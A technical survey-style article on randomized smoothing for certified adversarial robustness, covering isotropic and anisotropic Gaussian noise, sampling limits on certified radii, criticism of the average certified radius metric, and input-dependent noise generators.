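# Anisotropic and input-dependent noise in randomized smoothing certificates

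## Randomized smoothing with one noise level and its limits

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small, deliberately harmful changes in its input. The method makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The standard version uses Gaussian noise with the same strength in every direction and for every input. Since about 2020, researchers have proposed versions in which the strength differs between directions (anisotropic noise) or between inputs (input-dependent noise), mostly in the hope of proving resistance to larger changes. The limits of the standard version motivated these variants, but the standard proof does not hold for some of them.

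### Adversarial perturbations and certificates

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. Images from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, have well over 100,000. An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ that an attacker adds to an input x so that the classifier gives a different answer for x + δ than for x. Often a person can't see the difference between the two images. Researchers in this field usually measure the size of δ by its Euclidean (ℓ2) norm ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of norm 1 can change one value from 0 to 1, or 1,000 values by 8/255 each.

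Many defenses against such attacks were heuristics that worked against the attacks known at the time, and stronger attacks later broke most of them. A certificate is a proof that, for one particular input, the classifier returns the same class for every perturbation in some region, whatever attack is used. This region is called the certified region, and when it is a ball around the input, its radius R is the certified radius. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so the predicted class can still be wrong.

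Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method the form from which nearly all later work starts. The raw material is a base classifier f, any ordinary model, typically a neural network. A vote over noisy inputs then defines the smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

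N(0, σ²I) is isotropic Gaussian noise, meaning independent normal noise with standard deviation σ on every coordinate of the input. The noise level σ is a setting of g that, in the paper's words, "does not change with the input x". The construction does not depend on the internals of f, so it works for networks of any size. When the paper appeared, certification methods that analyze a network layer by layer had not been scaled to ImageNet. Noise at useful levels disturbs an image far more than the perturbations it guards against, so Cohen and colleagues train f on noisy images to keep it accurate.

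### The certificate and two ways to prove it

Let p_A be the probability that f returns the most likely class, A, under noise around x, and p_B the same probability for the runner-up. Write Φ for the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations: Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Cohen and colleagues proved that g(x + δ) = A whenever ‖δ‖ < R, with

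R = σm, where m = ½ [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

The factor m is the margin. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the margin is Φ⁻¹(p_A). At σ = 0.5, an image on which f returns the top class with probability 0.9 has a certified radius of 0.64, and one with probability 0.99 has a radius of 1.16. Earlier proofs by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues gave smaller radii for the same probabilities. No proof can give a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because for every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same probabilities makes g change its answer.

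One way to prove the result is to find the worst base classifier consistent with what is known. Take two classes and fix a perturbation δ. The only fact about f is that it returns A with probability at least p_A under noise around x, which leaves a budget of 1 − p_A for answering B. That budget does the most damage on points that are common under noise around x + δ and rare under noise around x. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of hypothesis testing, makes this exact: the worst f answers B where the ratio of the two densities is highest, until the budget runs out. For two Gaussians with the same σ, the ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore answers B on a half-space, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Under noise around x + δ it still returns A with probability

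Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other f with the same p_A does at least as well.

The second proof, based on 2019 work by Salman and colleagues and by Levine and colleagues, tracks the smoothed score of a class c without needing a worst case. This score is the probability p_c(x) that f returns c under noise around x. After the transformation Φ⁻¹, it changes by at most 1/σ for each unit of distance that x moves (Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz). *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) gives the argument for many classes. Moving from x to x + δ lowers the transformed score of A by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises that of any rival by at most the same amount. A rival can overtake A only if these two changes together close the initial gap, which requires 2‖δ‖/σ ≥ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), or equivalently ‖δ‖ ≥ R.

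Both arguments compare the same smoothed classifier at two points. In the half-space argument, the Gaussians around x and x + δ share one σ. If they didn't, the worst-case f would have a curved boundary. In the Lipschitz argument, p_c is a single function of x only because the same noise applies everywhere. If g used σ = 0.25 at x and σ = 0.5 at x + δ, the radius at x would hold for the classifier that uses 0.25 everywhere, and it would not constrain g's prediction at x + δ. Noise that varies by direction but not by input keeps the comparison valid and gives an ellipsoid instead of a ball.

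### Sampling, and the ceiling at 3.81σ

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They draw 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often f returns that class. From this count, they compute a Clopper–Pearson bound, the exact confidence bound for a proportion, which gives a lower bound on p_A that holds with probability 1 − α. They set p_B to one minus this bound, the largest value it allows, and report R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) with the lower bound in place of p_A. The procedure abstains if the bound does not exceed one half. With the conventional α = 0.001, the chance that sampling error makes any given certificate wrong is at most one in a thousand. Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card of the time.

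Merging all the rival classes into one can shrink the certified radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares this simplified radius with the one that uses separate values for p_A and p_B, which is never smaller and can be positive even when p_A is below one half. If f returns A 40% of the time and no other class more than 20%, the simplified formula certifies nothing, while the full formula gives a radius of about 0.29σ. The difference matters most at high noise levels, where the votes scatter over many classes. However, the full formula requires the procedure to control the error of two estimates at once.

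For most inputs the sampling itself costs little. In a worked example by Sun and colleagues, with 100,000 samples, σ = 1 and an estimated p_A of 0.99, the certified radius is 2.290, against 2.326 if 0.99 were the exact value. The easiest inputs fare worse. Suppose all n samples return the same class. The best lower bound on p_A is then α^(1/n), since with any smaller p_A a unanimous vote would have a chance below α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 this works out at

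0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.81.

No input can therefore have a certified radius above about 3.81σ, even if f returns the same class everywhere and the true robust radius is infinite. This limit is 0.95 at σ = 0.25, 1.91 at σ = 0.5, and 3.81 at σ = 1. Certifying large radii requires a larger σ, because taking more samples raises the limit only slightly, from 3.20σ with 10,000 samples to 3.81σ with 100,000 and 4.35σ with a million.

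### What a single noise level costs

The standard metric is certified accuracy at radius R, the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least R. At R = 0 it is close to ordinary accuracy. Cohen and colleagues plotted it for several noise levels and found that a low σ gives high certified accuracy at small radii but none at large ones, while a high σ certifies larger radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. On ImageNet, their best model for radius 0.5 used σ = 0.25 and had 49% certified accuracy at that radius and 67% accuracy without an attack. Their best model for radius 3.0 used σ = 1.0 and had 12% certified accuracy at that radius and 44% accuracy without an attack.

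Newer models show the same pattern. The figures below are from Sun and colleagues, who certified CIFAR-10 images using a pretrained diffusion model to remove the noise and a pretrained classifier to label the cleaned image. The entries are certified accuracy in percent, with 10,000 samples per image.

| Noise level | R = 0 | R = 0.5 | R = 0.75 | R = 1.0 | R = 1.5 | R = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
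| σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |

The zeros come from the sampling ceiling, which at 10,000 samples is 0.80, 1.60 and 3.20 for the three rows. At σ = 0.25, more than a third of the images are still certified at radius 0.75, but none are certified beyond 0.80. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) call this drop a "certified accuracy waterfall". Many of the images that lose their certificate there would presumably keep their class at much larger radii, but the noise is too weak to prove it. Heavy noise instead lowers accuracy, because it wipes out the detail that separates similar classes. In the left-hand column, accuracy falls by nearly 39 points from σ = 0.25 to σ = 1.0.

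That loss is uneven. At a point on a flat edge of the region where f returns some class, half of the noise lands on each side, and smoothing leaves the edge where it was. If the edge curves around the region, more than half of the noise lands outside, and g assigns the point to a neighboring class. The region of g is then smaller than that of f, and it keeps shrinking as σ grows. The effect can be drastic in high dimension, because Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a length close to σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.25 that is about 14, many times the radii in the table. If a ball-shaped region is surrounded by a single other class, g assigns even the ball's center to that class once σ√d exceeds the ball's radius. Smoothing still works because real decision regions are not balls and can be very long in some directions.

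In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) proved that bounded regions shrink in this way and measured the effect in real models. At σ = 0.12, their smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labeled 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles, its worst and best classes. At σ = 1.00, it correctly labeled 22% of cats and 68% of ships. They had already applied the usual remedy of training each model on noise of the matching strength. When they instead smoothed networks trained without noise, accuracy at σ = 0.5 was zero on more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes and 98% on one. This test separates the effect of the vote from that of noisy training, but it overstates the geometric effect because networks trained without noise also misclassify noisy images for other reasons.

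### The best noise level differs between images

A small σ suits an image near a class boundary, where heavy noise would make the classifier mislabel it, while a large σ suits an image deep inside its class, where light noise limits the radius that can be certified. Súkeník and colleagues illustrated this on a two-dimensional disc divided into two classes, one of them a very narrow sector. With σ = 0.6 for every point, the smoothed classifier lost part of the narrow sector. A noise level that varied with position and had the same average recovered some of those points, and the waterfall disappeared because points far from the boundary received more noise. This is a toy example, and varying the noise is much easier in two dimensions than it is for images.

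Sun and colleagues kept the pretrained model from the table fixed and measured the best σ for each image in the CIFAR-10 test set, meaning the σ that gives the largest certified radius. The ICLR version of their paper shows a histogram of the best σ over eight levels, from 0.125 to 1.0 in steps of 0.125. They report that the best level "varies substantially across samples", and the histogram's vertical axis ends just above 0.3, so no single level is best for close to half of the images. Alfarra, Bibi, Torr and Ghanem had already found in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020), with older models, that the best σ for a fixed network differed from image to image. The improvements in radius over a common σ of 0.25 occurred across the whole range of chosen values.

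Such a histogram measures how much certified radius one particular model loses by using a single noise level for every image. This is an upper limit on the gain from choosing σ per image. To find the best σ for an image, the experimenter certifies the image at every level and keeps the largest radius. A classifier that did this for each input would no longer be one smoothed classifier, so the proofs above would not cover it.

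### Average certified radius as a yardstick

Papers in this area often summarize the certified accuracy curve with one number, the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean certified radius over the test set, counting every misclassified input as zero. Mohapatra and colleagues computed ACR for CIFAR-10 models with σ from 0.12 to 3.00. It rose from 0.28 to a peak of 0.51 at σ = 0.50, then fell to 0.32, although the mean radius of the correctly classified images kept rising, from 0.34 to 1.80. ACR therefore partly reflects lost accuracy.

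*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a classifier that always returns the same class can reach any average certified radius (ACR), given enough noise samples. On inputs of that class its p_A is exactly 1, so its certified radius is limited only by the number of samples n and grows without bound as n does. The paper's example uses two equally common classes and σ = 1, and compares a constant classifier, which is wrong on half of the data, with one that has p_A = 0.9 on every input. The constant classifier's ACR is 0.565 against 0.544 with 50 samples per input, 0.750 against 0.756 with 100, and 0.913 against 0.909 with 200, and it stays ahead beyond that. The ranking of two fixed classifiers by ACR can therefore change with the number of samples.

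This happens because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius (from 2.3σ to 3.0σ) as raising it from 0 to 0.76, and any input with p_A below one half adds nothing to the ACR under the usual certification procedure. Sun and colleagues argue that this has led researchers to focus on inputs that were already easy. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, plain training with noise gives an ACR of 0.534 and an accuracy of 51.5% at radius zero, while CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest ACR, reaches 0.815 with an accuracy of 43.2%. To test their argument, they built a training method that discards hard images, gives easy ones more weight and searches for noise that still fools the network on them. It reached the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels they tried, with 0.844 at σ = 1.0. Such methods do certify more images at large radii, as the paper acknowledges,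 but partly at the expense of images near a class boundary.

Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on general-purpose smoothing published at top conferences between 2020 and 2024, and found that seven claimed the best results to date based on ACR alone, without an improvement at every radius. They recommend reporting either certified accuracy at each radius, using the best σ for that radius, or the distribution of p_A over the test set. The distribution of p_A is no longer meaningful when the noise level varies between inputs, because two images with the same p_A can have quite different radii. Input-dependent noise also makes it easy to raise ACR by giving more noise to images with p_A close to 1, which increases their radii but does nothing for hard images. Certified accuracy at each radius is therefore the fairer comparison.

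## Different noise in each dimension

The smallest change to standard smoothing is to give each dimension its own noise level and keep those levels the same for every input. On photographs, one could add more noise to the pixels near the border and less to those in the middle, where the object usually is. The smoothed classifier g still takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, but the noise comes from N(0, Σ) instead of N(0, σ²I).

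The covariance matrix Σ sets the shape of the noise. If Σ is diagonal with entries σ₁², …, σ_d², the noise is independent across coordinates and has standard deviation σᵢ on coordinate i.

### An ellipsoid from a change of variables

The certificate for this classifier follows directly from the isotropic one. Let A be the matrix square root of Σ, which for a diagonal Σ multiplies coordinate i by σᵢ. Noise from N(0, Σ) has the form Aη, where η is standard normal noise with level 1 in every direction. Now rescale the input to z = A⁻¹x and define a new base classifier f′(z) = f(Az), which undoes the rescaling and then applies f. Then

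f(x + Aη) = f(A(z + η)) = f′(z + η).

Smoothing f around x with N(0, Σ) is therefore the same as smoothing f′ around z with isotropic noise of level 1, and p_A and p_B have the same values in both descriptions. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any base classifier, including f′, so the prediction survives every shift of z no longer than the margin m (at exactly m, the worst case is a tie). A perturbation δ of x shifts z by A⁻¹δ, which has length √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). The prediction of g is therefore constant for every δ with

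√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ m, or, for a diagonal Σ, δ₁²/σ₁² + … + δ_d²/σ_d² ≤ m².

This region is an ellipsoid around x with semi-axis σᵢm along coordinate i, and it is the largest region one can certify from p_A and p_B alone. The rescaling pairs every f with exactly one f′, so any counterexample to a larger ball in the rescaled coordinates corresponds to a counterexample to a larger ellipsoid in the original ones.

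The argument is sound because the matrix A is the same for every input, so x and x + δ go to the same smoothed classifier. The noise shape can be chosen in any way, for example by hand or through training, as long as it is fixed before seeing the test input. Sampling works as before, but the limit from 100,000 samples now applies to each axis separately, so no semi-axis can exceed about 3.81σᵢ.

Several groups have derived this ellipsoid. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, obtained it from a Lipschitz bound and credit similar results to the appendices of two 2020 papers, one by Fischer and colleagues and one by Linyi Li and colleagues. Hong and Hong (2022), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing*, repeated the half-space argument with unequal variances. The worst base classifier still returns B on a half-space, but the boundary is perpendicular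 to Σ⁻¹δ instead of δ. Under noise centered at x + δ, this classifier returns A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)).

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most general form of the change of variables. Suppose that some noise ε, not necessarily Gaussian, has a certificate with radius R in some ℓp norm (ℓ1 sums the absolute changes, ℓ∞ takes the largest one). Then the noise Bε + μ, for any invertible matrix B and any fixed offset μ, certifies all δ with ‖B⁻¹δ‖_p ≤ R. The paper writes Σ for B, but B is a scale matrix like A above, not a covariance. The offset does not appear in the condition because adding μ to every input only replaces f with another fixed base classifier.

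### The Lipschitz route, and other kinds of noise

Eiras and colleagues set out to certify regions in any norm, so they put the Lipschitz argument in a general form. If the smoothed score of every class changes by at most L‖δ‖ when the input moves by δ, the prediction holds while

‖δ‖ ≤ (top score − runner-up score) / 2L.

What remains is to find L for a given noise distribution. For Gaussian noise the score is again Φ⁻¹(p_c), and the right measure of distance is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). Eiras and colleagues prove that L = 1 as follows. Write f_c for the function that is 1 where f returns c and 0 elsewhere. In any direction given by a unit vector u, the gradient of p_c satisfies

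uᵀΣ^(1/2)∇p_c(x) = E[f_c(x + Σ^(1/2)η) · uᵀη], with η standard normal.

Since the average of f_c is fixed at p_c, the right-hand side is largest when f_c is 1 on the region where uᵀη is largest, again a half-space, and 0 elsewhere. Its value is then the normal density at Φ⁻¹(p_c). The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p_c is one over that density, so the two cancel and the transformed score has slope at most 1.

The result is the same ellipsoid that the change of variables gives. Hong, Kundu and colleagues claim their method gives tighter certificates than a Lipschitz bound, but for Gaussian noise the two formulas are identical, and Hong and Hong had already noted that their theorem matches the one in *ANCER*. Choosing between the proofs is mostly a matter of convenience. A change of variables must start from an isotropic certificate, while the Lipschitz recipe can produce a certificate for noise that has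 no isotropic certificate.

Uniform noise leads to a different shape. Let coordinate i receive noise spread evenly between −λᵢ and λᵢ, so that the noisy copies fill a box around x. The probability p_c is then the average of f_c over the box. If the box slides a small distance t along coordinate i, it loses a slab on one side and gains an equal one on the other, each making up a fraction t/(2λᵢ) of the box. So p_c changes by at most t/(2λᵢ). Adding up the coordinates gives L = 1/2 for the stretched ℓ1 norm, and the prediction holds while

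|δ₁|/λ₁ + … + |δ_d|/λ_d ≤ p_A − p_B.

This region is a stretched cross-polytope (a diamond in two dimensions, an octahedron in three) with corners at distance λᵢ(p_A − p_B) along axis i. When all the λᵢ are equal, it reduces to an ℓ1 certificate that Yang and colleagues published in 2020. The change of variables and the Lipschitz recipe again give the same region.

A gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so no corner lies farther out than λᵢ, however many samples we draw. Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially, avoids this limit. For two classes, the certificate of Hong and Hong replaces the right-hand side with −log(2(1 − p_A)), which reaches 8.9 when all 100,000 samples agree. In standard deviations of the noise, the farthest certifiable corner is at about 1.7 for uniform noise and 6.3 for Laplace noise.

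Eiras and colleagues also certify mixtures of several Gaussians with different shapes. Their bound for mixtures uses the probabilities without the Φ⁻¹ transformation and certifies a distance of (p_A − p_B)/√(2π) in a norm that averages the components' Σ⁻¹ matrices. This distance is at most 0.40, compared with 3.81 for a single Gaussian at the sampling ceiling.

### A worked example in two dimensions

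Suppose a base classifier has two classes and a straight boundary perpendicular to axis 2, at distance 0.5 from x, so only movement along axis 2 can change the class. With isotropic noise at σ = 0.25, the boundary is two standard deviations away. This gives p_A = Φ(2) ≈ 0.977, a margin of 2 and a certified ball of radius 0.5, which just touches the boundary.

With a noise level of 0.5 along axis 1 and 0.125 along axis 2, the boundary is four standard deviations away, so the margin is 4. The certified region is an ellipse with semi-axes 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 and 4 × 0.125 = 0.5. It contains the old ball and has four times its area.

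The outcome depends on the boundary's orientation relative to the noise. If the boundary is at distance b and u is the unit vector perpendicular to it, the margin is b/√(uᵀΣu). The table uses this formula with exact probabilities and b = 0.5.

| Noise levels (axis 1, axis 2) | Direction of the boundary from x | Margin | Semi-axes | Area relative to the isotropic ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25 | axis 2 | 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
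| 0.5, 0.125 | axis 2 | 4 | 2.0, 0.5 | 4 |
| 1.0, 0.25 | axis 2 | 2 | 2.0, 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.5, 0.125 | axis 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.125 | diagonal | 1.37 | 0.69, 0.17 | 0.47 |

A shape that quadruples the area for an input with the boundary on axis 2 cuts it to a quarter for an input with the boundary on axis 1. Eiras and colleagues warn that a fixed anisotropic shape can do far worse than isotropic noise. A shared shape helps only if the sensitive directions are roughly the same for most inputs.

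Sampling shrinks the certified ellipse. With 100,000 samples, the certified margin is at most 3.81 even if every sample returns class A, so the margin of 4 cannot be certified and the semi-axes shrink to about 1.9 and 0.476. The ellipse then no longer contains the ball, whose radius shrinks only from 0.5 to about 0.493 because its margin of 2 is well below that limit. In practice the ellipse will probably be slightly smaller, since about three samples should fall across the boundary.

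The third row of the table avoids the problem. Its noise levels are twice those of the second row, and the exact ellipse is the same, but the margin is back to 2. After sampling, the semi-axes are about 1.97 and 0.493, and the ellipse covers everything the sampled ball covers. Doubling the noise does no harm when the boundary is straight, but it usually makes a neural network less accurate on real images, so the ceiling can be harder to avoid.

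### Comparing a ball with an ellipsoid

An ellipsoid and a ball can each contain points that the other lacks, so they can't always be ranked the way two radii can. Eiras and colleagues propose calling one certificate superior to another if both concern the same predicted class and the first one's region strictly contains the second's. An ellipsoid contains a ball of radius R around the same input exactly when m · min σᵢ ≥ R, because the left side is the radius of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid. The test for the stretched cross-polytope is the same, with λᵢ in place of σᵢ and p_A − p_B in place of m.

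When neither region contains the other, or when one does and the question is by how much, Eiras and colleagues compare volumes. The volume of the ellipsoid is m^d · σ₁σ₂⋯σ_d times a constant that depends only on the dimension d. Its d-th root, without the constant, is the proxy radius:

R̃ = m · (σ₁σ₂⋯σ_d)^(1/d).

The proxy radius is the margin times the geometric mean of the noise levels, and for isotropic noise it equals the ordinary radius. In the example, the ellipse with semi-axes 2.0 and 0.5 has a proxy radius of 1.0, twice that of the ball. Hong, Kundu and colleagues call the same quantity the Alternative Lebesgue Measure and acknowledge the equivalence.

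Volume is almost useless for comparison in high dimension. A proxy radius 10% larger means a volume larger by a factor of 1.1^d, which is about 10¹²⁷ for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 dimensions). The proxy radius keeps the numbers readable, but a single short axis barely affects it, a more serious problem that it shares with volume. Suppose the margin stays the same while one of the 3,072 noise levels falls by half and all the others rise by 1%. The volume grows by a factor of about nine trillion and the proxy radius rises by 1%, but the largest enclosed ball is half as wide.

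An attacker with an ℓ2 budget can choose the direction of the perturbation. If the budget is larger than m · min σᵢ, the attacker can leave the certified region along its shortest axis, however far the region extends along the others. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius must therefore use m · min σᵢ, the radius of the largest ball inside the region.

The proxy radius is too large even for random perturbations. In high dimension, a typical random perturbation stays inside the ellipsoid up to a length of about m divided by the root mean square of the 1/σᵢ, which is never more than the proxy radius. If half the dimensions have a noise level of 1.0 and the other half 0.1, the proxy radius is 0.32m, but a typical random perturbation is safe only up to a length of about 0.14m, and the largest ball inside the ellipsoid has radius 0.1m.

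For the same base classifier f, anisotropic noise with levels σᵢ gives a larger enclosed ball than isotropic noise at the smallest σᵢ only if the extra noise in the other dimensions raises the margin. This can happen when f makes scattered mistakes near x that more noise averages out. If f has a single straight boundary, the enclosed ball cannot be larger, because the ball certified with isotropic noise already reaches the nearest point on the boundary.

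A larger certified ellipsoid is directly useful when the perturbations of concern do not form a ball. In tabular data, a change of 1 in age is not comparable to a change of 1 in income, and using a fixed Σ amounts to choosing units for each column before smoothing. A larger ellipsoid also helps when the question is whether one particular perturbation is certified. Eiras and colleagues show pairs of CIFAR-10 images that look practically identical. The second image in each pair lies outside the best isotropic ball around the first but inside the anisotropic region.

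### One shape for a whole dataset

Hong, Kundu and colleagues tried two ways to choose a shape that all inputs share. The first is a hand-designed pattern based on the idea that the middle of a photograph carries most of the information. With (a, b) the position of a pixel relative to the center, the noise multiplier is

σ(a, b) = κ‖(a, b)‖_p² + ι, with p = 1, 2 or ∞,

where ι is the level at the center and κ sets how quickly it grows toward the border. They rescale each pattern so that the mean multiplier is about 1.0, which makes it comparable to an isotropic baseline with σ = 1.

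This pattern makes it hard to enlarge the enclosed ball, because the lowest noise level sets the ball's radius. Take p = 2, κ = ι = 1 and coordinates that run from −1 to 1. After rescaling, the noise level is 0.6 at the center and 1.8 in the corners. The enclosed ball has radius 0.6m, so the margin must be 67% higher than under isotropic noise to give the same radius. At an equal margin, the proxy radius is also slightly lower, at about 0.97m, because a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean. Any gain must come from f classifying the noisy images more reliably when the center is clearer.

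Their results fit this. When measured by the enclosed ball, the pattern improved certified accuracy only slightly over the isotropic baseline, and it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. When measured by the proxy radius, it gave a better trade-off.

The second way is to learn the shape of the noise. A small network of five linear layers receives a constant input in place of an image and outputs one noise multiplier and one mean offset for each pixel. It trains together with the base classifier on a loss that rewards correct answers on noisy images and larger noise. The noise term is either the mean of the multipliers, which favors the proxy radius, or their minimum, which favors the enclosed ball. A scaled hyperbolic tangent at the output caps the multipliers, because unbounded noise would make the training collapse. Since the network's input is constant, its output is the same for every image,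 and the ellipsoid certificate applies without modification.

The learned shape did better than the hand-designed one, again mainly by volume. On MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, some images had proxy radii as large as 6. At the sampling ceiling, a radius of 6 requires a geometric mean noise level of at least 6/3.81 ≈ 1.6, which is more than the whole range from black to white. The classifier can tolerate this much noise because much of an MNIST image is empty background, but an attacker can leave the background alone and change the pixels that form the digit.

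The gain was modest when measured by the enclosed ball. Hong, Kundu and colleagues explain that lowering the smallest noise level makes prediction easier but also shrinks the ball, so the trade-off hardly changes. On ImageNet the proxy radius improved moderately, and the learned noise maps show no fixed area of importance to the network, presumably because the objects vary too much in size and position.

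The paper plots these comparisons as curves and has no table for either shared shape. Its tables and main reported gains are for a third variant, which computes the noise from each input. The baseline in the curves is plain noisy training in the style of Cohen and colleagues at a single noise level. There is therefore little evidence that a shared shape beats well-trained isotropic smoothing at a given ℓ2 radius.

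### Full covariance matrices

A diagonal Σ can stretch the region only along the pixel axes. In the last row of the worked example, the stretched noise does worse than isotropic noise because the boundary lies diagonally. A covariance matrix with nonzero off-diagonal entries can rotate the ellipse so that its short axis points at the boundary. The same proof applies because A can be any invertible matrix.

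There is some reason to vary the noise by dimension for real networks. Eiras and colleagues took one CIFAR-10 image and computed the directions in which the network's confidence curves most and least. An anisotropic region reached much farther than an isotropic one in the plane of the most and the least curved direction, but was only slightly better in the plane of the two most curved directions. Such directions generally mix many pixels, so noise set separately for each pixel can only approximate them.

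The main obstacle to using a full covariance matrix is its size. An ImageNet image at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, so the matrix has about 23 billion entries, or 90 gigabytes at four bytes each. For CIFAR-10 it has 9.4 million entries, which is manageable. Hong, Kundu and colleagues suggest low-rank, block-diagonal or sparse matrices as compromises but use only diagonal ones in their experiments. They also point to RANCER, Rumezhak and colleagues' 2023 extension of *ANCER*, which handles rotated ellipsoids but adapts them to each input.

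When all inputs share one noise shape, one can apply a fixed rotation, such as the frequency transform used in JPEG compression, and then choose a noise level for each frequency. The same proof covers this case. The resulting covariance matrix is far from diagonal in the pixel basis but has only d free parameters.

### A different shape for each output

Some models return many labels for one input. An image segmentation model labels every pixel, and a node classifier labels every node of a graph, for example by assigning a topic to each paper in a citation network. An attacker who wants to change several labels must do so with a single perturbed input. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger et al., 2022) uses anisotropic noise to exploit this constraint.

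Their method targets models in which each output depends mostly on part of the input, such as the pixels near the one it labels. Each output, or group of outputs, gets its own covariance matrix, which puts little noise on the parts that matter for it and more noise elsewhere. For example, the label of a pixel in the top right corner of an image comes from a vote over copies of the image with light noise in that corner and heavy noise in the bottom left. Each output is a smoothed classifier whose covariance matrix is the same for all inputs, so its certified ellipsoid is valid.

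The ellipsoids become useful in combination. With isotropic noise, each label has a certified ball, and the certificates can't rule out that an attacker whose budget exceeds several of the radii could change all of those labels with one perturbation. Ellipsoids with different shapes rule out some of these simultaneous attacks.

Consider two labels and two input dimensions. Label 1 uses noise levels (0.25, 1.0), label 2 uses (1.0, 0.25), and both have a margin of 2. The ellipses have semi-axes (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5). A perturbation of length just over 0.5 along the first axis can change label 1, and one along the second axis can change label 2. To leave both ellipses at once, a perturbation must satisfy

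16δ₁² + δ₂² ≥ 4 and δ₁² + 16δ₂² ≥ 4.

Adding the two inequalities gives 17(δ₁² + δ₂²) ≥ 8, so a perturbation that changes both labels must have length at least 0.69. For any budget between 0.5 and 0.69, at least one of the two labels is therefore guaranteed to stay the same. At these budgets, certifying each label separately would guarantee neither, and two balls of radius 0.5 would also guarantee neither.

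Schuchardt and colleagues turn this reasoning into an optimization problem. The variables are the attacker's budget in each input dimension and a yes-or-no variable for whether each label survives. The program minimizes the number of surviving labels, subject to the total budget and to the rule that a label can change only if the perturbation leaves its region. This is a mixed-integer linear program, for which general solvers exist. Its optimum is a lower bound on the number of labels that survive any attack within the budget.

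The program is large when solved directly, because every input value and every label has its own variable. A color image of 512 × 1,024 pixels has about 1.6 million input values and 0.5 million labels. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore divide the image into a grid, use one noise distribution per cell for the outputs and one noise level per cell for the inputs, and round the margins to a few levels. With a 2 × 3 grid and ten levels, 66 variables remain. They also derive a relaxed linear version, which is faster to solve and may underestimate the number of surviving labels but never overestimates it. Sampling the noise takes additional computation, since each cell's labels need their own set of noisy images.

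According to the paper, the method gives both higher accuracy and stronger certificates than earlier ones on image segmentation and node classification. This improvement is not guaranteed in general. The combined certificate is always at least as good as counting the same ellipsoids one by one, but whether it beats isotropic smoothing depends on how much each output relies mainly on nearby parts of the input. If every output relied equally on the whole image, heavy noise on distant regions would reduce accuracy as much as heavy noise nearby.

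### A noise generator that sees the input

Hong and Hong's theorem assumes a fixed Σ and a fixed mean offset μ, but their method doesn't fix a single noise shape. A small convolutional network, the noise generator, outputs a map of noise levels and a map of offsets, each with one value per pixel. The generator trains together with the base classifier on three losses. The first rewards correct answers on noisy images. The second pulls the smallest noise level toward a chosen target σ₀, since only the smallest level enters their certified radius, m · min σᵢ. The third keeps the offsets small so that they don't distort the image.

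In the reported results, the method certified 68% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 and 45% at radius 1.5, compared with 43% and 14% for the method of Cohen and colleagues. At radius 3.5, the figures were 12% and 0%. On ImageNet at radius 3.0, they were 30% and 12%. Generating the noise added negligible time, with each ImageNet image taking 27.43 seconds instead of 27.09 on the same four graphics cards.

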